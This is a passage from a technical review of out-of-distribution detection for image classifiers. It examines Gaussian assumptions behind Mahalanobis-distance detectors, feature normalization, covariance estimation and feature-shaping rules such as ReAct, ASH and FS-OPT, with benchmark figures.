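A Gaussian has this form, with $f(x)$ proportional to $e^{-x/2}$. The multivariate Student's t and the multivariate Laplacian in which all units share one random variance also have it. Within a class, ranking inputs by any of these densities orders them from nearest to farthest. If every class has the same $f$, ranking inputs by their highest class density gives the same order as ranking them by $s(h)$. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then gives the same decisions whichever $f$ we assume, so replacing the Gaussian with the correct heavy-tailed curve would not improve detection.

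The argument fails if the contours of equal density are not ellipsoids, as with independent Laplacian units, or if the classes have different covariances. For example, it fails for two Gaussian classes with variances 1 and 9, even though neither has heavy tails.

Performance can change even when the ranking doesn't. When all units share an exponentially distributed variance, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies at three times the average squared distance, so the detector accepts more OOD images than it would with Gaussian classes. This happens because the ID and OOD features overlap more, not because the detector assumes Gaussian features. A detector based on the true class density would accept the same images.

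### Cut-offs from a Gaussian formula

Heavy tails cause errors when the cut-off comes from a Gaussian formula instead of real ID images. The error is small at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a single unit with variance 1, 95% of values lie within 1.96 of the mean if the unit is Gaussian and within 2.12 if it is Laplacian. The error is larger at lower false-alarm rates. At 0.1%, the Gaussian cut-off is 3.29, but about 1% of Laplacian values lie beyond it, ten times as many as intended.

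With many units, one would take the cut-off from the chi-squared distribution, which the squared distance follows if the features are Gaussian. The table gives the share of ID inputs that such cut-offs would reject.

| Actual distribution of the ID features | Cut-off meant to reject 5% | Cut-off meant to reject 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One Laplacian unit | 6.3% | 0.95% |
| 2048 independent Laplacian units | 15% | 2.6% |
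| 2048 units sharing one exponential variance per image | 35% | 33% |

In the last row, both cut-offs are close to the average squared distance because the squared distance of a 2048-unit Gaussian vector is rarely far from its average. FPR95 avoids the problem because its threshold comes from ID images, but a detector deployed with a chi-squared cut-off does not.

### Feature norms vary too much

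Müller and Hein investigated why the detector works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others. Their main example is a SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. With NINCO as the OOD dataset, its FPR95 is 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for a ViT-B/16 that has an accuracy of 84.5%. The ViT was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization.

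Their first check uses the feature norm. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of a Gaussian class's covariance matrix, and $\mu_i$ the coordinates of its mean along the eigenvectors. The squared norm then has mean $\sum_i(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2)$ and, after simplifying the expression in their lemma, variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\|h\|^2)=\sum_i\big(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\big).$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the squared norm differs from its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most this variance divided by $\varepsilon^2$. SwinV2-B has 1024 units. If each had mean 1 and variance 1, the squared norm would average 2048 with a standard deviation of 78, and the norm itself would vary by only about 2%.

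The norms of a Gaussian class concentrate like this only if many directions contribute to the variance. If one direction carried most of it, the norms could vary widely. So Müller and Hein also drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their norms with those of the real features. The real norms varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. They made the same comparison for four ViT-B/16 checkpoints, and only the augreg model's norms varied about as little as a Gaussian's.

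Next they drew quantile plots. They subtracted each class's mean from its training features, took the values along one direction, divided them by their standard deviation, and plotted the sorted results against the corresponding quantiles of a standard Gaussian. Gaussian values would fall on a straight diagonal line. In all three directions plotted, the values for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3-B, another transformer, left the line in the tails, where they were far more extreme than Gaussian values would be. The augreg ViT's values stayed close to the line.

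The quantile plots combine all 1,000 classes, so they would curve even if each class were Gaussian, provided the classes had different variances. These differences in variance account for part of the tail in SwinV2-B, but they can't explain why norms within single classes also vary more than they would if the classes were Gaussian, so the norms are better evidence against Gaussian classes than the plots are.

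### Classes with unequal covariance

To test the shared covariance, Müller and Hein compared each class's covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ with $\Sigma$. In coordinates where $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, the relative error of the shared variance along a unit direction $u$ is $u^\top A u$, where $A=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Its mean square over all directions in $D$ dimensions is

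$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A)^2}{D(D+2)}.$$

Averaged over classes, this is 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT-B/16, as mentioned earlier, and 0.24 for DeiT3-B. The square roots of these averages show that the variance of a class typically differs from the shared variance by about 50% in SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B and by 22% in the augreg ViT.

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. If all classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, estimating each class's covariance from 1,280 images would give a value of about $2/1280=0.0016$. The augreg ViT comes closest to meeting this assumption, and its value is still thirty times larger.

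Linderman, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found the same thing with a different measure. They computed the distance between the covariance matrices of every pair of ImageNet classes in a ViT-B/16, and found that these distances were systematically larger than those for simulated classes that share one covariance. They also found that a class with above-average variance in one direction tends to have it in nearly all directions, except the few with the largest variance, which means that much of the difference between classes is in overall scale.

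### Small features look familiar

Variation in the scale of the features can affect the score more than their content does. For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein plotted the norm of each test image's features against its Mahalanobis distance. Both ID and OOD images were far from every class mean when their norms were large and close to at least one class mean when their norms were small, so the detector accepted OOD images with small norms. Of the networks they examined, only the augreg ViT showed no correlation between norm and distance.

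They then multiplied the OOD features by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. Doubling the OOD features reduced the false-positive rate to zero, while halving them raised it to 100%. The rate stayed at 100% even when the constant was zero, which made every OOD feature vector zero.

Müller and Hein see this as contradicting tight Gaussian clusters around the class means, but exactly Gaussian classes can have the same problem in high dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID training image from its class mean averages exactly $D$, which is 1024 here, because $\Sigma$ is estimated from the same images' deviations from their class means. If the nearest class mean is 25 Mahalanobis units from the origin, the zero vector has a squared distance of only 625, so the detector would score it as more typical of the class than almost any real member. This happens because Gaussian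 density is highest at the mean, even though almost no samples lie near it in 1024 dimensions.

OOD images can have large or small feature norms. In most of the networks for which Müller and Hein plotted norms, NINCO images tended to have larger norms than ImageNet images. Synthetic images of noise or a single colour usually had small norms. The larger norms on NINCO are compatible with the lower feature averages that Guan and colleagues found on OOD images, because a few units with very high activations can raise an image's norm without raising its average much.

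### Dividing features by their norm

As a remedy, Müller and Hein propose Mahalanobis++, which replaces each feature vector $h$ with $h/\|h\|$. They recompute the class means and the covariance from the normalized training features, normalize each test image's features too, and otherwise leave the score unchanged. Two images whose features point in the same direction then get the same score.

Normalization moved the quantile plots for SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B closer to the diagonal. It also reduced the covariance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B, while the deviation for the augreg ViT stayed at 0.05. With SwinV2-B, the 5% of ID test images that the detector rejects came from 728 classes after normalization, up from 634. Random rejection would give about 920 classes, so the detector still rejects images from some classes more often than others.

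They tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets: NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The averages over the 44 models were as follows.

| | Original features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, all five datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| FPR95, near-OOD (NINCO, SSB-hard) | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| FPR95, far-OOD (the other three) | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| AUROC, all five datasets | 89.1% | 91.2% |

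Normalization lowered FPR95 for 41 of the 44 models. For SwinV2-B, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. It rose for two augreg ViTs, the Base model (25.7% to 28.3%) and the Large one (21.0% to 23.9%), and for a ResNet-50 (49.5% to 52.0%). Müller and Hein attribute the two ViT results to norms that were already stable, which left little for normalization to correct.

Normalization had more mixed effects on the ResNet-50. It lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data, which consists of unfamiliar classes in ordinary photographs, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the easier far-OOD datasets. Average AUROC improved slightly, from 86.5% to 87.5%, so whether the result counts as a failure depends on the metric.

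Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, that any detector should reject. A network fails a test if its detector accepts 10% or more of the images. SwinV2-B failed ten tests with its original features and none after normalization, and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on images and captions went from 14 failures to none. Of the 39 networks with published results, four passed all the tests before normalization and 19 passed them all afterwards. However, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, still failed 15 tests, down from 16. Three networks, including the ResNet-50, failed one more test than before.

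### Does better normality cause the improvement?

Müller and Hein argue that normalization works because it makes the features fit the detector's assumptions better. The results for the augreg ViTs support this, since their features already fit the assumptions well and they gained nothing from normalization. But normalization has other effects too, and the covariance deviations Müller and Hein published do not closely track the detection results.

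| Network | Covariance deviation, before and after | FPR95, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | 0.05, 0.05 | 25.7%, 28.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23, 0.18 | 25.0%, 21.0% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21, 0.14 | 25.5%, 21.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24, 0.15 | 39.8%, 32.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26, 0.12 | 41.6%, 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (miil) | 0.12, 0.09 | 47.1%, 30.4% |

All six networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. ConvNeXtV2-B's features violate the shared-covariance assumption nearly as badly as SwinV2-B's, yet before normalization its detector was slightly better than the augreg ViT's. The miil ViT's deviation from the assumption was fairly small and hardly changed with normalization, but its detector improved more than SwinV2-B's did.

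Across the eleven networks with published deviations, the correlation between the original deviation and the original FPR95 is only about 0.1. The reductions in deviation and in FPR95 have a correlation of 0.5, but this drops to 0.14 without the augreg ViT. Eleven networks is a small sample, and the deviation measure ignores the tails within classes, so a better measure of normality might correlate more strongly with FPR95. Still, these correlations don't show that detection improves because the features fit the shared covariance more closely.

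The rescaling experiment suggests that normalization also helps in another way. Multiplying only the OOD features by a constant moved the false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, while the ID features, and therefore their normality, did not change. Normalization stops OOD images from being accepted as ID just because their features are small. This would help even if the ID features became no more Gaussian, and it is probably the main reason for the better results on synthetic images.

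The ranking argument also implies that if the classes differed from Gaussians only in having a heavier-tailed $f$, assuming the right $f$ would not change any decisions. Any benefit from a better Gaussian fit must therefore come from more similar covariances, more nearly ellipsoidal contours, or less overlap between ID and OOD features.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested whether removing the norm entirely is the best choice. They divided each feature vector by a power of its norm:

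$$\phi_\beta(h)=\frac{h}{\|h\|^\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, $\beta=1$ scales them all to length 1, and values in between reduce the variation in norms without removing it. The best value depended strongly on the network and the dataset, which suggests that the variation is not purely harmful.

To choose $\beta$ without OOD data, they multiplied two properties of the ID features. The first was the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring features vary. The second was how steeply the within-class variance falls from the directions where it is largest to those where it is smallest. A lower product went with a lower FPR95, and choosing $\beta$ by this product usually gave better results than setting it to either 0 or 1.

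These results don't rule out normality as the cause of the improvement. A Gaussian's norms vary a little, so the value of $\beta$ that makes the features most nearly Gaussian need not be exactly 1. A more direct experiment would rescale each feature vector so that the norms within each class kept their order but followed the distribution implied by the fitted Gaussian. If that worked as well as normalization, the improvement would come from a better fit; otherwise, discarding the norm would matter apart from its effect on the fit.

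Detection can also improve without changing the features. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different class means vary. This term helped considerably on the original features, though less than normalization did, and using both gave the best average results. The smallest distance alone leaves out useful information, whatever the shape of the classes.

### Different checkpoints of one architecture

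Müller and Hein's results also show that it is risky to say that a detector works or fails "on a ViT" or "on a ResNet-50". The table gives FPR95 for eight of their checkpoints, averaged over the five OOD datasets. The last column is for ReAct, which clips large features before computing the energy score.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
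| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 36.0% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16, original recipe | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% | 34.6% |
| ViT-B/16, image–caption pretraining | 86.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg on ImageNet-1K only | 79.2% | 49.6% | 48.0% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50, torchvision's second set of weights | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 99.4% |
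| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% | 42.1% |

The first two ViTs make the cleanest comparison because they started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and differ only in the learning rate and augmentations used for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The augreg2 model is slightly more accurate, but its Mahalanobis detector accepts twice as many OOD images. Its feature norms also vary much more, and its covariance deviation is 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the other model. So fine-tuning can determine whether the features are close to Gaussian.

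The two ResNet-50s differ even more. On the torchvision checkpoint, ReAct does worse than the original Mahalanobis detector. Its FPR95 is 99.4% and its AUROC is 27.6%, so it usually scores OOD images as more ID-like than ID images. On the other checkpoint, which was trained to pull together the features of images from the same class, ReAct has the lowest FPR95 in the row and the original Mahalanobis detector is almost useless.

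Neither accuracy nor architecture predicts these differences, so a histogram of one ResNet-50's features may be a poor guide to how well a detector performs on another ResNet-50.

### Subtracting a background distance

Gaussian features do not guarantee good detection either. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) simulated two Gaussian classes with 1024 independent units, each with standard deviation 0.25. The classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first unit and 0 in all the others. The OOD inputs came from two Gaussians that were the same except that their means in the first unit were −3 and 3.

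The first unit alone separates the ID and OOD inputs almost perfectly, because the OOD means are eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. But the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 83.1%. The first unit adds about 64 to an OOD input's squared distance, while the other 1,023 units add about 1,023 to every input's, with a standard deviation of 45. Random variation in these irrelevant units therefore often hides the difference.

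Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. They then subtract the squared distance to this background Gaussian from the squared distance to each class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)-(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

The score is again minus the smallest value over the classes. The class and background Gaussians are nearly identical in the irrelevant units, so their contributions cancel. The remaining value is close to 0 for ID inputs and about 55 for OOD inputs, and the AUROC rose to 100%.

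Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. ID and OOD images differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but hardly at all in the rest. Subtracting the background distance raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%.

They also replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, learned density models that can represent non-Gaussian shapes. Using a flow for each class gave an AUROC of 76.1%, about one point better than the Gaussians, and subtracting a background flow raised it to 78.3%. Adding a background model to the Gaussians had gained six points. The flows had only one layer, so they may have fitted the features poorly, but these results suggest that non-Gaussian shape was not the main problem.

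The benefit of the relative distance also depends on training. For a pretrained ViT-B/16 that had not been trained on CIFAR-100 labels, the relative distance raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning, the original distance was slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the irrelevant directions. Janiak and colleagues likewise found the largest gains on networks that had not been fine-tuned on the in-distribution classes.

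Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance, lowered the average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on near-OOD data but raised it from 29.1% to 30.5% on far-OOD data. Normalizing the features helped more. Doing both gave a worse average FPR95 than normalizing alone (38.9% against 34.9%).

Linderman and colleagues relate the relative distance to a Bayesian mixture model, in which a new image may belong to a known class or an unseen one. All classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the mean of an unseen class comes from a broad Gaussian over the whole feature space. When the training classes contain many images and are far apart compared with their width, the relative distance gives nearly the same ranking as the probability that the image belongs to a known class. The relative distance therefore keeps the Gaussian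 assumption for ID features and adds one for OOD features.

### Errors in the covariance matrix

The detector may also fail because the covariance is poorly estimated, whatever distribution the features follow. Small errors matter most in directions with little variance, because inverting the covariance matrix magnifies them.

A shortage of training images can't explain the detector's failures on ImageNet-1K if the classes share a covariance matrix. If the features were Gaussian, 1.28 million training images and 2048 units would give an estimated variance within about 8% of the true variance in every direction. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 and 512 units, the estimate could be off by about 20%. Estimating a separate matrix for each class is much harder. For a ViT-B/16 with 768 units and 1,280 images per class, the estimate could be as low as a twentieth of the true variance in some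 directions and about three times the true variance in others.

Linderman and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, in which each class has its own covariance matrix, but the model shrinks it toward the shared one by an amount that depends on how much the classes differ in the training data. The full-covariance version could still overfit with high-dimensional features, so they also built versions that ignore correlations between units. They report the clearest benefits when classes differ in covariance and have few images each. In the full-covariance version, the density of a class is a Student's t even though the underlying model is Gaussian, because uncertainty about the covariance makes the tails heavier.

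Heavy tails also make the covariance harder to estimate. If each image has its own exponentially distributed variance, the 5% of images with the largest variance contribute 20% of the covariance estimate. Normalization limits the influence of these images, so it can also help without making the features Gaussian.

A covariance matrix can also be unreliable because some directions have almost no variance in the training data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives this as the reason for normalizing features, and adds $10^{-5}$ to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix so that the inverse exists. The added constant limits the weight of these directions, but normalization alone does not solve the problem. For example, if all feature vectors had the same length, dividing by that length would rescale the covariance without changing any Mahalanobis distance.

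Another option is to discard those directions. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the largest variance, before computing the Mahalanobis score. The table shows AUROC with and without this reduction.

| ID data | Directions kept | Near-OOD, all and reduced | Far-OOD, all and reduced |
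|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 84.2%, 85.7% | 89.7%, 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 58.7%, 73.7% | 69.4%, 80.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 128 | 61.9%, 73.5% | 74.7%, 82.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 512 | 55.4%, 53.8% | 74.3%, 70.8% |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, keeping fewer directions raised AUROC by more than normalization did on average in Müller and Hein's experiments. These gains are hard to attribute to normality, because dropping some directions doesn't make the remaining ones more Gaussian. They fit the view that low-variance directions add mostly noise to the distance.

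On ImageNet-1K, the same step made detection worse. The means of 1,000 classes can differ in up to 999 directions, so keeping only 512 may discard some that separate the classes. Directions with little variance can also be useful for detection. Janiak and colleagues computed the score from subsets of the directions, and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k had its lowest FPR95 when they used mainly the low-variance ones. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for CIFAR-100.

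## What do feature-shaping detectors assume about out-of-distribution data?

A feature-shaping detector lowers some feature values and raises others before computing a score. This helps only if the lowered values are relatively common on OOD images, so every shaping function depends on an assumption about OOD data. The best-known rules assume that OOD images have too many very large features, and some also treat very small features as a sign of OOD data. None of these rules requires OOD features to follow a Laplacian distribution. Mondal and colleagues argue that one can infer the assumed OOD distribution from the shape of the function, but several distributions lead to similar functions, and benchmark results don't show which one is right.

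### From shaped features to an energy score

The detector applies a function $f$ to each feature $h_i$, computes the logits with the network's own weights, and combines them into the energy score:

$$\ell_c=\sum_i w_{c,i}\,f(h_i)+b_c,\qquad E=\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

A higher $E$ means a more ID-like image, though some papers define the energy with a minus sign. With 1,000 classes, $E$ is always between the largest logit and 6.9 above it, so it mostly reflects how high the classifier scores its top class.

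One very large feature can therefore make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Suppose a network has three units and two classes with weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, −0.5, 0), and no biases. An ID image with features (1.2, 1, 0.9) has logits 2.0 and 0.1 and an energy of 2.14. An OOD image with features (0.4, 0.6, 6) has an energy of 6.50, almost all of it from the third unit. If we clip every feature at 1, the ID image's energy falls to 2.04 and the OOD image's falls to 1.68, so the ID image now has the higher energy.

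### ReAct, VRA, ASH and FS-OPT

ReAct clips each feature at a threshold $c$, so $f(z)=\min(z,c)$. Sun and colleagues set $c$ at the 90th percentile of ID features, which is 1.00 for their ResNet-50. They chose that percentile using images of Gaussian noise as sample OOD data. Averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, clipping lowered FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. The result depends strongly on the percentile, with FPR95 at 44.6% for the 99th and 74.6% for the 65th.

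VRA clips features at an upper cut-off $\beta$ and also sets those below a lower cut-off $\alpha$ to zero, so $f(z)=\min(z,\beta)$ for $z \ge \alpha$ and $f(z)=0$ otherwise.

Xu and colleagues designed it to approximate the function they had derived from measured ID and OOD densities. With a ResNet-50, its FPR95 on the same four datasets was 25.5%, and a variant that adds a constant to the middle values reached 23.3%.

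ASH works on an image's whole feature vector rather than on one feature at a time. It sets a fixed percentage of the features to zero, starting with the lowest. ASH-P leaves the remaining features as they are, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{S_1/S_2}$, where $S_1$ is the sum of all the features and $S_2$ is the sum of those that remain. On ImageNet, the usual settings remove 60% of the features for ASH-P, 65% for ASH-B and 90% for ASH-S.

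The factor in ASH-S measures how heavy the tail is within a single image. If an image's features follow a half-Gaussian, the top 10% account for 26% of their sum, and the factor is about 48. If they follow a half-Laplacian, the top 10% account for 33%, and the factor is about 21. Doubling every feature leaves the factor unchanged. ASH-S therefore tends to give lower scores to images whose activity is concentrated in a few units, whatever the width of the distribution. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) uses the same idea in a detector called LTS, which multiplies the logits by $(S_1/S_2)^2$, with $S_2$ taken over the top 5% of features, and leaves the features unchanged.

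Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a shaping function, often called FS-OPT, from ID data only. They divide the range of feature values into 100 equal intervals. For each image, they add up $w_i z_i$ over the features in each interval, where $w_i$ is the weight of unit $i$ for the predicted class. This gives a vector $I$ of 100 contributions that sum to the largest logit, apart from the bias. The shaping function multiplies the features in interval $k$ by a constant $\theta_k$. Among all vectors $\theta$ of a given length, the one that maximizes the difference between the average ID and OOD logits is

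$$\theta\propto \mathbb E_{\text{ID}}[I]-\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}[I].$$

Zhao and colleagues then drop the OOD term. Dropping it changes nothing if the OOD average points in the same direction as the ID average and is shorter. For a ResNet-50, the cosine of the angle between the two averages was at least 0.96 for seven of eight OOD datasets and 0.84 for the eighth, MNIST. The OOD average was 0.42 to 0.91 times as long as the ID average.

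When the two vectors have nearly the same length, their difference can point in a very different direction from either one, even if the angle between them is small. For ImageNet-O, where the cosine is 0.99 and the length ratio is 0.91, the optimal $\theta$ is roughly 50 degrees away from the one computed without OOD data. For iNaturalist, it is only about 12 degrees away. Consistent with this, using the real OOD data raised AUROC from 59.3% to 70.2% on ImageNet-O but made almost no difference on the other seven datasets.

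FS-OPT thus makes an assumption about average contributions without specifying a distribution. If features of equal value had equal average weights on ID and OOD images, parallel averages would mean that the two densities are proportional except near zero, where features contribute almost nothing. OOD features would then look like ID features with extra values near zero. But the weights differ somewhat. Zhao and colleagues found that features below 0.5 tend to have negative weights, especially on ID images, so their function reverses the sign of small features.

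### A loss that balances separation and compression

Mondal and colleagues look for the best shaping function given an ID and an OOD distribution. They replace the original feature $Z$ with a random one, $\tilde Z$, which is Gaussian with mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c(z)$ when $Z=z$. The mean $\mu$ plays the role of the shaping function. Let $Y$ be 0 for ID images and 1 for OOD images. They minimize

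$$L=-D(\tilde Z)+\alpha\,\big[I(Z;\tilde Z)-\beta\,I(\tilde Z;Y)\big].$$

$D(\tilde Z)$ is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the ID and OOD distributions of $\tilde Z$, one in each direction. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of two densities, taken under one of them, and it grows as the distributions become easier to tell apart. The bracketed term is the information bottleneck. In it, the mutual information $I(Z;\tilde Z)$ measures how much information the new feature carries about the old one, and $I(\tilde Z;Y)$ measures how much it carries about whether the image is OOD. A large $\alpha$ therefore favours functions that discard detail that doesn't help to identify OOD images.

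A Gaussian example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the ID and OOD features are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart, and let $\mu(z)=Wz$ and $\sigma_c=1$. Each divergence is then $W^2/(2(1+W^2))$, and $I(Z;\tilde Z)$ is $\tfrac12\log(1+W^2)$. Raising $W$ from 1 to 3 increases each divergence from 0.25 to 0.45, close to its limit of 0.5, while the mutual information increases from 0.35 to 1.15 and has no limit. Beyond some point, a steeper function makes the objective worse because the mutual information penalty grows by more than the divergence terms.

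For other distributions, they minimize the loss numerically, starting from $\mu(z)=z$. They can treat each unit separately only because they assume units are independent given $Y$. The optimal $\sigma_c$ was never zero in their simulations, but their detector uses only $\mu$.

The loss doesn't fully determine the shaping function. Divergences and mutual information don't change when we multiply $\tilde Z$ by a constant or add a constant to it, so $\mu$, $2\mu$, $-\mu$ and $\mu+5$ have the same loss, provided $\sigma_c$ scales accordingly. The energy score does change. Adding 5 to every feature adds a different amount to each logit, and reversing the sign of every feature can reverse the ranking. The starting point of the optimization probably leads to a sensible version, but the theory doesn't explain why small features should become zero rather than some other constant. Mondal and colleagues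 acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover the scoring function.

### Shapes for three OOD distributions

They assume Gaussian ID features throughout and try three distributions for the OOD features.

Their main Gaussian example gives both distributions a standard deviation of 0.5, with an ID mean of −0.5 and an OOD mean of 0.5. The optimal function rises for small positive values and falls for large ones. With a larger $\alpha$, it becomes flat at large values, as in ReAct. The example doesn't match a ResNet-50 well. In the example, the OOD features are on average two standard deviations higher than the ID features, whereas Guan and colleagues found lower averages on OOD images.

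In the Laplacian case, the ID and OOD features are both centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.66 for ID and a scale of 1 for OOD. The optimal shaping function is zero for small values, then jumps and rises roughly linearly. At large values it flattens or falls, depending on $\alpha$.

The third distribution puts most OOD features where ID features are rare. Mondal and colleagues measure how many ID standard deviations a feature is from the ID mean and model this distance with an inverse Gaussian, a right-skewed distribution on the positive numbers. Its mean is 3.3 in their main example. The resulting function looks much like the Laplacian one.

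From these shapes, they infer what each existing rule assumes.

| Rule | Small features | Large features | OOD distribution inferred by Mondal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Unchanged | Clipped | Gaussian, with a large $\alpha$ |
| FS-OPT | Sign reversed | Reduced | Gaussian, with a small $\alpha$ |
| VRA | Set to zero | Clipped | Heavier-tailed than a Gaussian |
| ASH | Set to zero | Kept or scaled up | Heavier-tailed than a Gaussian |

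Clipping appears in all three cases when $\alpha$ is large, so we can't use it to distinguish the distributions. The inference therefore depends almost entirely on what happens to small features. The conclusion is plausible for ASH-S too, but for a different reason. Its scaling factor directly favors light tails.

### The likelihood ratio in the Laplacian example

The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density shows how strongly a single feature value points to an OOD image. For a Laplacian with scale 1 against a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.66, its logarithm is

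$$\log\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(z)}{p_{\text{ID}}(z)}=\frac{z^2}{2(0.66)^2}-|z|+\log\frac{0.66\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\approx 1.15z^2-|z|-0.19.$$

It is negative up to $|z|\approx1.03$ and positive beyond, so larger features point to OOD data and smaller ones to ID data.

The log-ratio of two zero-mean Gaussian densities with different variances is quadratic in $z$, with no linear term, while that of two zero-mean Laplacian densities is linear in $|z|$. The table shows the ratio itself for three pairs of distributions, all with a standard deviation of 0.66 for ID features and 1.41 for OOD features, so that only the shapes differ.

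| Distance from zero | Gaussian ID, Laplacian OOD | Gaussian ID, Gaussian OOD | Laplacian ID, Laplacian OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 11 | 17 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 14 |

If the ID features are Gaussian, their density falls so quickly that the shape of the OOD distribution hardly matters at a distance of 3. The shape of the ID distribution matters far more. If the ID features are Laplacian instead, an ordinary ID image with 2048 independent units has about three features beyond 3, and a detector based on the Gaussian–Laplacian ratio would count each as evidence of more than 1,000 to 1 that the image is OOD. This is a realistic concern for ResNet-50, since the upper percentiles that Sun and colleagues published follow a half-Laplacian.

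The example also casts doubt on the link between heavy tails and zeroed small features. Here the OOD density at zero is lower than the ID density, so the function that Xu and colleagues derived, $z+\lambda[1-r(z)]$ with $r$ the ratio of OOD to ID density, would raise small features slightly. Mondal and colleagues' function sets them to zero, probably because the log-ratio stays between −0.41 and 0 for all values below 1.03. These values therefore give similar evidence about whether an input is OOD, and the information bottleneck favours mapping them to a single value. This would explain why the function is flat there, but not why its value is zero.

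The width of the OOD distribution also affects which features Xu and colleagues' function lowers. If the Laplacian has the same variance as the ID Gaussian, OOD features are more common than ID features below 0.32 and above 1.54, and the function lowers both ends, as VRA does. If the OOD features are instead Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, they are more common below 0.57 and rarer above it. The function then lowers small features even though the OOD tail is lighter than the ID tail, so a rule that removes small features does not have to assume heavy tails.

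If the units were independent and we knew both densities, the best detector would add up the log-ratios of all the features, without using the energy score or the classifier's weights. Only experiments, or a theory that includes the weights, such as Zhao and colleagues', can justify shaping the features and then applying the energy score.

### The piecewise linear function

Mondal and colleagues propose a piecewise linear function (PLF) that can approximate the optimal shape for any of their three OOD distributions, instead of choosing one distribution. The function is a straight line from $y_0$ to $y_1$ between zero and a first breakpoint $z_1$, where it may jump upward to $y_2$. It then continues with slope $m_1$ up to a second breakpoint $z_2$, and with slope $m_2$ after that, without another jump. The function has seven parameters, and the search sets the two breakpoints indirectly, as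 quantiles of the absolute ID features.

Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, selects the parameters. It tests 100 settings, of which the first 80 are random. Each test passes ID images and sample OOD images through the shaped network and measures how well the energy score separates them. The sample OOD images depend on the benchmark:

- Gaussian noise images for the ImageNet comparison with other shaping rules.
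- Part of iSUN, a collection of scenes, for the corresponding CIFAR comparison. iSUN is also one of the eight OOD datasets in that test.
- Images from TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O for the OpenOOD benchmark, which also uses other images from both collections for testing.

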